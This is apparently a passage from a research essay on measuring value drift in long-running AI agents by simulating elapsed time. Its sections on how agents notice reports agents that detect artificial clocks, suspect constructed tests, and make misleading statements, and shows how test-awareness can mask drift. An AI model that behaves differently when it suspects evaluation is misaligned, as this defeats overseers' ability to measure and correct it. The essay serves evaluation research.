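Jung and colleagues simulated elapsed time by intercepting requests for the system time. When an ordinary program requests the time from the operating system, libfaketime returns the simulated time, so the agent's code needs no changes. They confirmed that the simulated date reached the agents' system prompts, their command-line clocks and the timestamps in two memory systems. Scheduled jobs, including one memory system's nightly consolidation, also started at the right simulated times. The benchmark originally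 simulated time by writing dates into the prompts, which changes what the model reads but not when timers go off or how fast memories fade.

This is good evidence that a virtual clock can restore clock-reading mechanisms, at least when they run on the laboratory's own machines. Remote services are harder to include. If a model provider's server adds the real date to each prompt, the model may see both that date and a simulated date months away from it.

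To check whether the simulator altered the results, Jung and colleagues ran 50 scenarios from Gaia2, a benchmark in which events arrive while an agent is using simulated phone apps. They repeated each scenario seven times on the original software and on two versions of SCLATE. Events arrived in the same order and within 2 seconds of their scheduled time. The pass rates overlapped, and a run on SCLATE differed from a run on the original about as often as two runs on the same software differed. These scenarios are short and measure task success, so they don't show that 40 compressed days would leave an agent with the same priorities as 40 real ones.

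### What moves the clock

Other environments use different rules. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) places an agent in a simulated company for one working day and grades its conduct, such as whether it keeps a confidence or makes a promise that someone else has to approve. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) has agents follow weeks of recorded news, market prices and social media posts, and scores the accuracy and timing of their alerts, forecasts and routine tasks.

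| Environment | What moves the clock | What the design loses |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Each action adds time, and the agent can choose to let more pass | The real time the model takes to think |
| CoworkerBench | Each model turn adds 30 seconds, and waiting adds the rest | Anything that runs alongside the agent's work, such as a live meeting |
| SCLATE | Real time passes while the agent works, and the clock then jumps to the next event | A fair comparison between fast and slow models, and most of the speedup if the agent is busy |
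| ReLiveGym | Only the agent's waiting | The time the agent spends working, and the world's reactions to the agent |

If real time passes while an agent works, the results depend on the speed of the computers. Barres and colleagues cite a Gaia2 result in which one model's success on time-sensitive tasks rose from 0% to 34.4% when researchers removed the delay caused by generating text. In a long drift test, a slow server could make an agent miss deadlines, receive complaints and write notes about them. The laboratory might then attribute the resulting change to the agent's experience with customers rather than to the slow server.

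Advancing the clock by a fixed amount each turn avoids this problem but creates another, because elapsed time and step count then rise together. While a CoworkerBench agent works, each turn adds 30 seconds to its clock, so only waiting can separate elapsed time from step count. The limit of 200 turns allows 100 minutes of work, while the median working day lasts eight hours, so most of the day passes in waits.

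An agent that decides how long to wait also decides how many steps the test contains. CoworkerBench agents failed 573 checks because they waited past a deadline and 450 because they left for the day while work was still coming in. On ReLiveGym's browser tasks, agents that set their own sleep times sometimes skipped whole days.

More frequent waking can also do harm. On ReLiveGym's forecasting task, agents that managed a list of scheduled wake-ups woke more often than those that chose when to sleep. They kept moving their forecasts toward a firm yes or no, and many of those overconfident forecasts were wrong. Both groups had the same weeks of news, so elapsed time alone can't explain the difference. The study measured forecasting, but an agent that reconsiders a rule every time it wakes could similarly keep shifting its view in one direction. A faithful test therefore has to reproduce the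 deployment's wake-up system as well as its calendar.

### Recorded worlds and responsive ones

A virtual clock supplies no outside events, so ReLiveGym replays recorded ones. At each simulated moment, the agent can see only what was public at that point in the recording. All the material dates from after March 1, 2026, later than the tested models' known training data, so their training is unlikely to have covered what happened next.

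The recorded world does not respond to the agent. If the agent warns that a prediction market is about to move, no trader receives the warning, and the price follows its recorded path. This hardly matters for the markets in the study, each with at least $100,000 in trades, because one observer's alert would probably not have moved the price. But replay restores only the part of a world-dependent mechanism that does not respond to the agent, so it cannot reproduce customers learning that arguing gets refunds.

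CoworkerBench scripts events to happen at set times or when the agent does something specific, while language models play the coworkers and write their own replies. A coworker acts only when the agent's actions reach it or a scripted event triggers it. This makes the simulated day easier to repeat, but coworkers can't start conversations among themselves, so a rumor that the agent gives in to pressure could spread only through the agent's actions or a scripted event.

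The choice of model for the simulated people also matters. Barres and colleagues replaced the coworkers' model with two others on 30 tasks and found no significant change in the average scores of three agents. But one agent passed different tasks. Its pass rates on individual tasks correlated at only 0.47 with those under the original coworker model, compared with 0.84 when that model was run again. Over 90 days, such differences could give the agent quite different histories to learn from.

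Real people could play the customers and coworkers, but the simulated clock could then run only modestly faster than real time. Barres and colleagues also had 54 professionals do the agent's job with the clock running at eight times normal speed, so a working day took up to an hour. At that pace, playing a customer or coworker for 90 working days would take each participant about 90 hours, and hurried people may not behave as they would at work.

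### How agents notice

Agents sometimes work out that their clock is artificial. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a company in which personal agents divided up a team's work over one morning. Two employees privately refused to work with a colleague who had harassed them, and another agent kept asking why. The two employees' agents had to choose between being honest, keeping the secret and getting the work assigned. The study measured deception and disclosure, which are closer to values than recall is, but a single morning can't show drift.

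Taraz and colleagues had a judge model search the reasoning of 350 agents, running on seven open-weight models, for signs that the agents thought the situation was artificial. In 38 cases (11%), the agent noticed only that the environment was simulated, and about 85% of the remarks concerned time advancing with each tool call. One agent worked out that checking for messages moved the clock by about 5 seconds, so four minutes would take about 48 checks. Another 90 agents (26%) suspected that someone had constructed the situation, the people or the data. They had asked frontier models to look for such giveaways in the environment's output, but more than a third of the agents still noticed something.

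The clues that a clock is simulated all reach the model as text. In CoworkerBench, timestamps advance by exactly 30 seconds each turn during uninterrupted work. In ReLiveGym, an agent can read dozens of articles without the clock moving. SCLATE's clock is harder for the agent to detect because it runs normally whenever the agent is active, but a live web page with the real date would expose it.

Agents with access to a second clock can measure how far a simulated clock departs from real time. In 2026, agents in a timed OpenAI evaluation wrote to a public wiki, which stamped each edit with the real time. In *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) compared those timestamps with the times the agents reported from their internal clock. In 71 measurements from 53 user names, the internal clock ran at a median of 0.435 times real speed during normal work, or about 26 minutes per real hour. In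 11 measurements made by the agents themselves, it ran at 1.0 to 18.9 times real speed when they used a special wait command.

A test with such a clock has no single compression factor. An hour of work and ten minutes of waiting at ten times real speed would advance the internal clock by about 126 minutes in 70 real minutes, a factor of 1.8. The same clock would give a busier agent a lower factor.

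### What awareness does to a measurement of values

An agent that thinks it is in a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may take more risks because nothing seems to be at stake. In the company simulation, 83% of the two employees' agents that suspected a constructed situation made false or misleading statements, compared with 74% of those that showed no awareness and seven of the ten that had noticed only the simulated environment. Taraz and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the first two groups to differences between models. Their data rule out a large effect of suspicion but not a modest one, which could easily be as large as the drift a laboratory is trying to measure.

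An agent's awareness that it is being tested distorts measured drift less if it stays constant, because drift is a difference between two measurements. The distortion is greater if awareness grows during the run, as the agent sees more timestamps or records in its notes that time is simulated. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 20% of cases when it thinks the situation is real and in 5% when it thinks it is a test. If it suspects a test in 10% of cases on day 1 and 60% on day 90, its measured rate falls from 18.5% to 11%, although its priorities have not changed.

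Growing awareness can also hide real drift. Suppose the same agent's rate of breaking the rule in situations it believes are real rises from 20% to 35%. The measured rate on day 90 is then 17%, so the laboratory would report a slight improvement even though the agent had become much more willing to break the rule.

Experimenters can make the clock less regular. CoworkerBench can advance its clock for thinking, by either the measured delay or the amount of text, but Barres and colleagues leave this off so that every model has the same day. A laboratory that follows one agent over time has less need to compare models, so it could accept the irregularity. It would still have to keep real dates out of every web page, file and message that the agent can read.

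Alternatively, the laboratory can tell the agent from the start that time is simulated. This leaves less room for the agent's awareness of the simulation to grow during the test, but the results then describe an agent that knows it is in a simulation, while the laboratory's customers will use the agent outside one.

Monitoring the agent's reasoning at each checkpoint would show whether it is becoming more aware of the simulation. A simple search for suspicious sentences would overcount. In the company simulation, the first search found 3,768 sentences, but only 38% treated the world as constructed, and many of the others accurately described how a deployed agent works. Monitoring also requires access to the model's reasoning, which many providers hide, and it misses suspicions that the agent doesn't express. Discarding the runs in which an agent noticed the simulation could bias the result,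 because those agents may also be the ones that read their instructions most carefully.

A better check is for the laboratory to restore a copy of the first-day agent and give both agents the day-90 test with the same clock. Both then see the same artificial timestamps, so a difference between them is more likely to come from what the older agent has stored. The laboratory can then delete any notes about simulated time and test the older agent again. If its behavior returns to normal, the notes were probably responsible. If it doesn't, the cause could be ordinary drift. But the agent may also have spent weeks granting careless refunds because it believed no real money was involved, and deleting the notes would not remove that habit.

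## Experiments that separate step count from elapsed time

Watching one deployed agent at a steady pace can't show whether steps or time caused its drift, because the two rise together. Suppose each interaction adds $\alpha$ to the drift and each day adds $\beta$, so that after $n$ interactions and $t$ days

$$D = \alpha n + \beta t$$

An assistant with $r$ interactions a day has completed $n = rt$ of them by then, which gives

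$$D = (\alpha r + \beta)\,t$$

Measurements over time can determine the sum $\alpha r + \beta$ but not its two parts. Suppose the assistant with 40 interactions a day reaches a drift score of 0.45 on day 90. Interactions alone could have caused this, at 0.000125 each, and so could elapsed time alone, at 0.005 a day. Both explanations fit the deployment data perfectly, so no regression on that data can distinguish them, and measuring the agent more often wouldn't help. But they predict different scores for the six-hour laboratory run: 0.45 if interactions cause the drift, and about 0.001 if elapsed time does.

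A regression on real records would give separate estimates for step count and elapsed time because real traffic is uneven. Those estimates would depend on the unusual weeks, such as a holiday with few messages, when customers also ask for different things.

A two-week trial of an emotional-support agent called PAIR shows how easily step count and elapsed time can be confounded. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) reports that participants used the agent about equally often throughout, while their messages became an estimated 4.3% shorter each day. For someone with two sessions a day, that is a decline of 2.2% per session. People may have learned from each session how little they needed to tell the agent, or the novelty may have worn off as the days went by. The trial measured users' behavior, not the agent's values, but a chart of the agent's values over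 the same two weeks would be just as ambiguous.

### Two assistants at different rates

Running two copies of the same agent at different rates, one at 40 interactions a day and the other at 4, separates step count from elapsed time. The busy copy reaches 360 interactions on day 9. The quiet copy reaches 360 on day 90, when the busy copy has completed 3,600. The table shows the drift scores expected under three explanations.

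| Copy | Interactions | Day | Only interactions matter | Only time matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 360 | 9 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Quiet | 360 | 90 | 0.045 | 0.45 | 0.126 |
| Busy | 3,600 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The busy copy's scores are the same in every column, so only the quiet copy provides new information. If it scores 0.126, the extra 81 days account for 0.081, or 0.001 a day. The busy copy's extra 3,240 interactions account for 0.324, or 0.0001 each. The six-hour run should then show a drift of about 0.36, a fifth less than the deployment's.

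The comparison works even if drift isn't linear. If drift levels off early, the formula is wrong, but a step-counted mechanism would still produce equal scores at 360 interactions.

The experimenter has to set the message rates rather than compare a company's busiest branch with its quietest, because the branches' customers probably differ. If 44 messages arrive each day, a program can pick 4 at random for the quiet copy and send the other 40 to the busy one.

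Even then, the quiet copy's 360 interactions have longer gaps between them than the busy copy's first 360, run to a later date, and include 90 days of changes in the world instead of 9. Equal scores would be good evidence that the drift is step-counted, unless two effects of time cancelled out. Unequal scores would show that time matters, but not whether the agent's software or the world caused the difference.

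### Changing one thing at a time

A laboratory can first give two copies of an agent the same recorded inputs at different intervals, say 6 seconds and 36 minutes. The recording has to include the tools' outputs as well as the users' messages. If the cause of drift is step-counted, the copies should not differ. They also should not differ if the cause is world-dependent, because both copies see the same world. If the cause is clock-reading, they should differ. Modgil's interval sweep had this design, though it tested a monitor, not an agent.

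An idle copy of the agent isolates the effect of waiting. After the agent has completed 360 interactions, the laboratory makes three copies of it. It tests the first immediately, the second after halting it completely for 81 days, and the third after leaving it running for 81 days without messages. The halted copy should score the same as the first. If it doesn't, the test is noisy or the provider has changed the model. The running copy will differ from the halted one if a timer or a fading memory has changed it, or if one of its scheduled checks has read something new.

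Some effects of waiting appear only when work resumes. If an instruction about refunds fades during the wait, the agent's priorities may stay the same until customers start praising it for quick refunds. All three copies should therefore handle a few dozen more identical requests before a second test.

Shifting the date separates the effects of the calendar date from those of the time between inputs. Two copies of the agent receive the same inputs at the same intervals, but one copy's clock is set 26 weeks ahead, which keeps the weekday and hour the same. Dates inside the recorded messages have to move by the same amount. Memory decay with a fixed half-life depends only on elapsed time, so it should affect both copies equally, as should a job that runs at 3:00 every night. A difference between the copies would point to the date itself as the cause, for instance because it appears in the prompt.

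The remaining comparison tests whether changes in the world cause drift. Both copies of the agent have the same number of interactions, at the same intervals and on the same dates. One receives only the kinds of requests that arrived in the first week, and the other receives requests from the whole 90 days, including the injury claims that follow the heater recall on day 46. Only world-dependent mechanisms should produce a difference between the copies. If the requests are recorded, the comparison will miss any drift that depends on customers reacting to the agent.

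### A small factorial experiment

A factorial experiment tests every combination of the conditions, so unlike separate comparisons, it can show whether one cause strengthens another. With 360 or 3,600 interactions, 9 or 90 days on a virtual clock, and a frozen or changing world, there are eight combinations.

In the changing world, the heater recall comes halfway through the run, whatever the simulated date, after which injury claims make up 20% of requests. The last three columns of the table show the drift that three hypothetical mechanisms would each cause on their own. The step-counted mechanism makes the assistant slightly more lenient with each interaction (0.0001). The clock-reading mechanism shifts its priorities a little with each nightly consolidation (0.002). The world-dependent mechanism adds 0.0003 with each injury claim.

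| Interactions | Simulated days | World | Growing leniency | Nightly consolidation | Injury claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 9 | frozen | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 360 | 90 | frozen | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 3,600 | 9 | frozen | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 3,600 | 90 | frozen | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 360 | 9 | changing | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 360 | 90 | changing | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 3,600 | 9 | changing | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
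| 3,600 | 90 | changing | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

The laboratory estimates the effect of simulated time by subtracting the average score of the four 9-day combinations from that of the four 90-day combinations. Both groups have the same mix of interactions and world states, so the effects of those two conditions cancel out. Regrouping the eight combinations by each of the other two conditions gives their effects in the same way.

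Testing combinations matters because the recall's effect depends on how many injury claims a run contains. The recall adds 0.11 to the drift in a run of 3,600 interactions, which contains 360 claims, but only 0.01 in a run of 360 interactions, which contains 36. A laboratory that tested the changing world only in short runs would conclude that the recall had little effect on drift.

Each combination needs several runs to average out chance. Suppose scores within a combination have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the laboratory does ten runs of each, 80 in all. The estimated effect of simulated time then has a standard error of about 0.02, small enough to detect the 0.16 change that consolidation would cause. It is harder to establish whether the recall matters more in longer runs, because that estimate has a standard error of about 0.045 and the expected difference is only 0.10. The runs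 don't depend on each other, so with enough machines the experiment takes no longer than its longest run, 14.7 hours at the speeds assumed earlier.

All the agents should take the final test with the same date in the prompt. The laboratory should also repeat a few of the 9-day runs in real time. If the real-time and simulated runs differ by more than chance would explain, some component is probably not reading the virtual clock.

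### The nearest experiments on agents

An experiment published in November comes close to this design, but on a scale of seconds. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The screen may change while such an agent works out where to click. Chen and Wang ran five tasks under three conditions. In Paused, the task stops until the agent responds. In Live, it keeps changing. In Replay, the agent sees the same changes at the same times as in Live, but a response that was right at the start still counts as correct.

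Comparing Paused with Replay shows whether seeing the changes affects the agent, and comparing Replay with Live shows whether the changes make its response wrong. One agent succeeded in 96% of trials in Replay and 29% in Live, so most of its failures in Live came from actions that were no longer valid.

Some of these failures happened because the agent was too slow. In one task, a notification disappeared after 4 seconds, and an agent that needed 5.3 seconds missed it every time. In another, the agent had to click a moving balloon and missed even when it met the deadline, because it aimed at the balloon's old position. Chen and Wang then kept the timing of every event fixed and changed only which screenshot supplied the position. At the higher speeds they tested, success rose from 0% to 100%. This is stronger evidence than comparing a fast model with a slow one, because the two models would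 differ in more than speed.

The study measured whether clicks succeeded, and its tasks are too short to show a lasting change in an agent's priorities. But a laboratory could test for drift under similar conditions. For example, an agent could handle refunds for a company in three conditions. In the first, the refund period stays at 60 days. In the second, the company announces halfway through the run that the period is now 30 days, but the simulated customers and supervisors still accept decisions made under the old policy. In the third, the company makes the same announcement, and the customers and supervisors object to those decisions. A difference between the first two conditions would come from reading about the new policy, and a difference between the last two would come from the objections, which the agent may record in its notes.

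Studies of AI companions cover longer periods. *RealCompanion* (2026) cites a July study by Venkit, Prabhakar and colleagues, *Best friends, not forever*, which evaluates persona collapse and behavioral drift over long horizons. Such studies can separate steps from time only if they vary the spacing of sessions as well as their number. If one schedule has 30 daily sessions and another has 60, a difference in drift could come from the extra sessions or the extra days. A third schedule, with 30 sessions on alternate days, would match the first in sessions and the second in days. A study of value drift would also have to test what the companion favors, not only its persona.

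### Running a machine more often

Engineers have long faced the same problem with machines that sit idle most of the time. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* gives the example of a washing machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the median falls to about 10 months. In both cases, the median bearing fails after about 5,000 loads.

Engineers call this use-rate acceleration. It relies on reciprocity, the assumption that the number of cycles to failure doesn't depend on the rate of use. Heat can make this assumption false, as in the toaster, and so can deterioration while the product is idle. For example, a washing machine seal whose rubber perishes after ten years won't perish in a ten-month test, however many loads the machine washes.

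When reciprocity fails, engineers often use a power rule. If $R_U$ is the ordinary rate of use and $R$ the rate in the test, the test shortens the product's life by a factor of

$$AF = \left(\frac{R}{R_U}\right)^p$$

The number of cycles before failure is the rate multiplied by the life, so it changes by a factor of $(R/R_U)^{1-p}$. If $p$ is 1, the number stays the same and reciprocity holds. If $p$ is below 1, the product survives more cycles at the higher rate, as some copier parts do. Engineers estimate $p$ by testing at two or more rates.

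An agent laboratory could do the same with the number of interactions before drift crosses some threshold. Suppose an assistant crosses it after 25 days at 40 interactions a day (1,000 interactions), and after 5 days at 400 a day (2,000 interactions). Raising the rate tenfold brings the crossing only five times sooner, so $p$ is about 0.7. At one interaction every 6 seconds, the rule predicts a crossing after about 5,900 interactions. The six-hour run would end at 3,600, and the laboratory would report no crossing, although the deployed assistant crosses on day 25.

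That prediction extrapolates a power law fitted over a tenfold change in rate to a 360-fold change, and agents' software often has sudden cutoffs. For example, the Claude Code bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which no power law fitted to gaps of a few minutes would have predicted.

The washing machine is also simpler than an agent because each load strains the bearing about equally and the bearing doesn't affect the next load. An agent's actions can affect its later tasks. For example, an agent that grants one refund may receive more refund requests. But agents are easier to compare, because a laboratory can start every run from an exact copy of the same agent, while engineers have to use different bearings.

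### Execution time and software aging

Software engineers have also had to choose which kind of time to count. In the late 1970s, Musa noted in *Software Reliability Modeling* that early models had treated software failures as a function of calendar time. Musa argued that the strain on a program depends much more closely on execution time, the time the processor spends running it. A sample printout in the paper lists 136 failures in about 25 hours of execution, spread over 96 calendar days. Musa reported testing the execution-time model on more than 20 software systems, and used a separate model of the debugging process to convert the execution-time results into dates.

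Execution time is closer to an agent's step count than calendar time is, since execution time and step count both stop while the program is idle. But a model that reasons for two minutes before replying uses far more execution time than one that replies at once, even if each writes a single note. Musa was also counting failures caused by faults already in the program, whereas drift is a change in the agent itself, so the same hour of execution can have a different effect depending on what came before.

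Musa used the term "test compression factor" for the relation between testing time and the operating time it represents. Engineers could calculate it in theory, but in practice they could only estimate it from a similar project with similar tests. Without it, they could track a program's progress during testing but not determine its absolute failure rate in use. Agent researchers are in much the same position, because a six-hour run with a compression factor of 360 doesn't necessarily contain 90 days' worth of drift. Comparing two versions of an agent may still be useful, as long as compression distorts both in the same way.

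Later researchers studied software aging, in which software deteriorates as it runs, typically because it gradually uses up memory and other resources. Matias, Barbetta and colleagues (2010), in *Accelerated degradation tests applied to software aging experiments*, identified which features of the workload aged a web server and tested the server with those features raised to several levels above normal. They then fitted a curve to the results and extrapolated it back to normal use, which cut the experiment time by a factor of nearly 685. At that rate, a 90-day deployment would take a little over three hours.

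An accelerated test can save time and still give a wrong estimate. In *Using accelerated life tests to estimate time to software aging failure*, Matias, Trivedi and Maciel (2010) compared their accelerated estimates with failures on the real system and found that the observed mean time to failure fell within the estimate's 90% confidence interval. This is encouraging, but a wide interval could contain the observed value even if the estimate were poor, and the speedup was only sevenfold.

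These tests make the workload harsher, whereas the washing machine test only makes it more frequent. For an agent, this would mean raising the share of customers who argue from 6% to 60%, measuring the drift at several levels in between, and extrapolating back to 6%. This could reveal a slow step-counted effect in far fewer interactions. But at 60%, the agent might write a note that its customers are unusually hostile, and start refusing requests it would otherwise have granted. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* cites a similar problem in hardware, where a company spent heavily to remove a fault that appeared only under extreme stress and would never have occurred in ordinary use.

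### Stress, then wait

*SWARE* (Torquato de Melo, Umesh and colleagues, 2017) describes a three-phase software-aging experiment that includes a version of the idle twin. Experimenters first put the system under heavy load. They then remove the load and wait, usually for about as long as the load lasted. If the system recovers, it was only overloaded, but if it stays slow, it has probably aged. Finally, they restart the system or move its work to a fresh machine and check whether performance returns.

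They tried this on a cloud server over 13 days. To load it, they repeatedly attached and detached 15 virtual disks while a web server on the same machine answered 2,000 requests a second. During the wait, response times and errors stayed high, although the web server had previously handled this many requests easily. When the researchers moved the web server to a fresh machine, it recovered.

The web requests continued during the waiting phase, so the experiment shows that the damage outlasted the disk operations, but not that it would have persisted without any activity. An experiment on agents would have the same problem if it stopped the customers' messages but left the half-hourly checks running. This is why the idle twin needs a halted copy for comparison.

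Waiting can also help distinguish lasting drift from a passing reaction. Suppose an assistant has dealt with a hundred angry customers and now refuses reasonable requests. If a day without messages restores its earlier behavior, something in its software has probably expired, such as a session that closed and took the angry exchanges out of the context. If the refusals persist, the laboratory can imitate the last phase of *SWARE* in stages. It clears the context, then restores the first day's notes, and finally restores the first day's weights, testing the agent after each stage. The stage at which the old behavior returns shows where the agent stored the change. With a server, the same procedure shows only whether a fresh start helps.

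### Batteries that age at rest

Batteries show the distinction between steps and time clearly, because they wear out both from use (cyclic aging) and from sitting on a shelf (calendar aging). A laboratory that charges and discharges a battery continuously can fit years of cycles into months, but it leaves out most of the calendar aging that would occur over those years.

Geslin, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic cycling enhances battery lifetime*, compared the usual constant-current tests with discharge patterns that resemble real driving. According to DRIVEN Car Guide's *Harder, better, faster, longer?*, they tested 92 cells with 47 patterns over two years. With the same average current and voltage range, changing the pattern gave up to 38% more equivalent full cycles, a count that adds partial discharges together. The constant-current tests had therefore underestimated how long the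 batteries would last on the road. In their analysis, the researchers identified slow pulses in the current and aging from elapsed time as important.

The timing of interactions can also matter for agents, even when the number of steps and the average interval are the same. The leaky accumulator with a half-life of 150 seconds stays well below its threshold of $10a$ when interactions are 36 minutes apart. If the same 40 daily interactions arrive in two bursts of 20, with 15 seconds between messages, the level crosses the threshold and reaches about $11a$ by the end of each burst. A laboratory test with evenly spaced messages would miss this crossing, even if it ran for the full 90 days. The test should copy the real gaps between messages, or shrink the gaps and the half-life by the same factor.

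The battery researchers also varied the discharge rate, from a full discharge in 2 hours to one in 10. A thousand discharges take 83 days at the first rate and 417 at the second, so the number of cycles no longer determines the elapsed time. But a faster discharge requires a stronger current, which itself strains the battery. Hurrying the people who play an agent's customers has the same drawback, because it changes the agent's inputs as well as the intervals between them.

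Whether an EV battery ages more from cycling or from time depends on how much the vehicle is used. In *Real World Data Shows EV Batteries Outperform Lab Predictions*, Geslin told Technology Networks that cycling matters more for buses and delivery vans, which are nearly always in use or charging. For private cars that are mostly parked, "time becomes the predominant cause of aging over cycling".

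In the drift equation, the share of drift from each cause also depends on how often the agent is used. With 0.0001 of drift per interaction and 0.001 per day, the two causes contribute equally at 10 interactions a day. At 40 a day, interactions cause 80% of the drift, and at 4 a day, time causes 71%. A fast test that predicts the drift of a busy customer-service agent fairly well could therefore badly mispredict the drift of a personal assistant used a few times a day, even if both run the same software.

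The equation also assumes that the two contributions simply add up. Many battery models make the same assumption, and *The Impact of Path Dependent Degradation on the Lifetime of Lithium-Ion Batteries* (Raj, 2021) tested it. Eight groups of cells went through the same proportion of rest and cycling in different orders. Under some conditions the groups aged differently, especially with constant-current cycling at higher rates. Adding separate estimates of calendar and cyclic aging also underestimated how long the cells would last.

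The order of active and idle periods could matter even more for an agent. Suppose one assistant handles 360 interactions in its first 9 days and then sits idle for 81, while another sits idle for 81 days and then handles the same 360 interactions in 9. On day 90, both have the same age and interaction count. If a nightly job rewrites the whole memory even on idle days, a note from the first assistant's first active day goes through 90 rewrites by then, while one from the second assistant's first active day goes through 9. If a qualification in the note has a 98% chance of surviving each rewrite, its chance of lasting to day 90 is 16% in the first assistant and 83% in the second.

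The factorial experiment would miss this, because it spreads the interactions evenly over each run. A laboratory would have to add runs in which the idle period comes first, last or in the middle. It would also need runs with the nightly job switched off. If the agents' scores become equal without the job, the job caused the difference.
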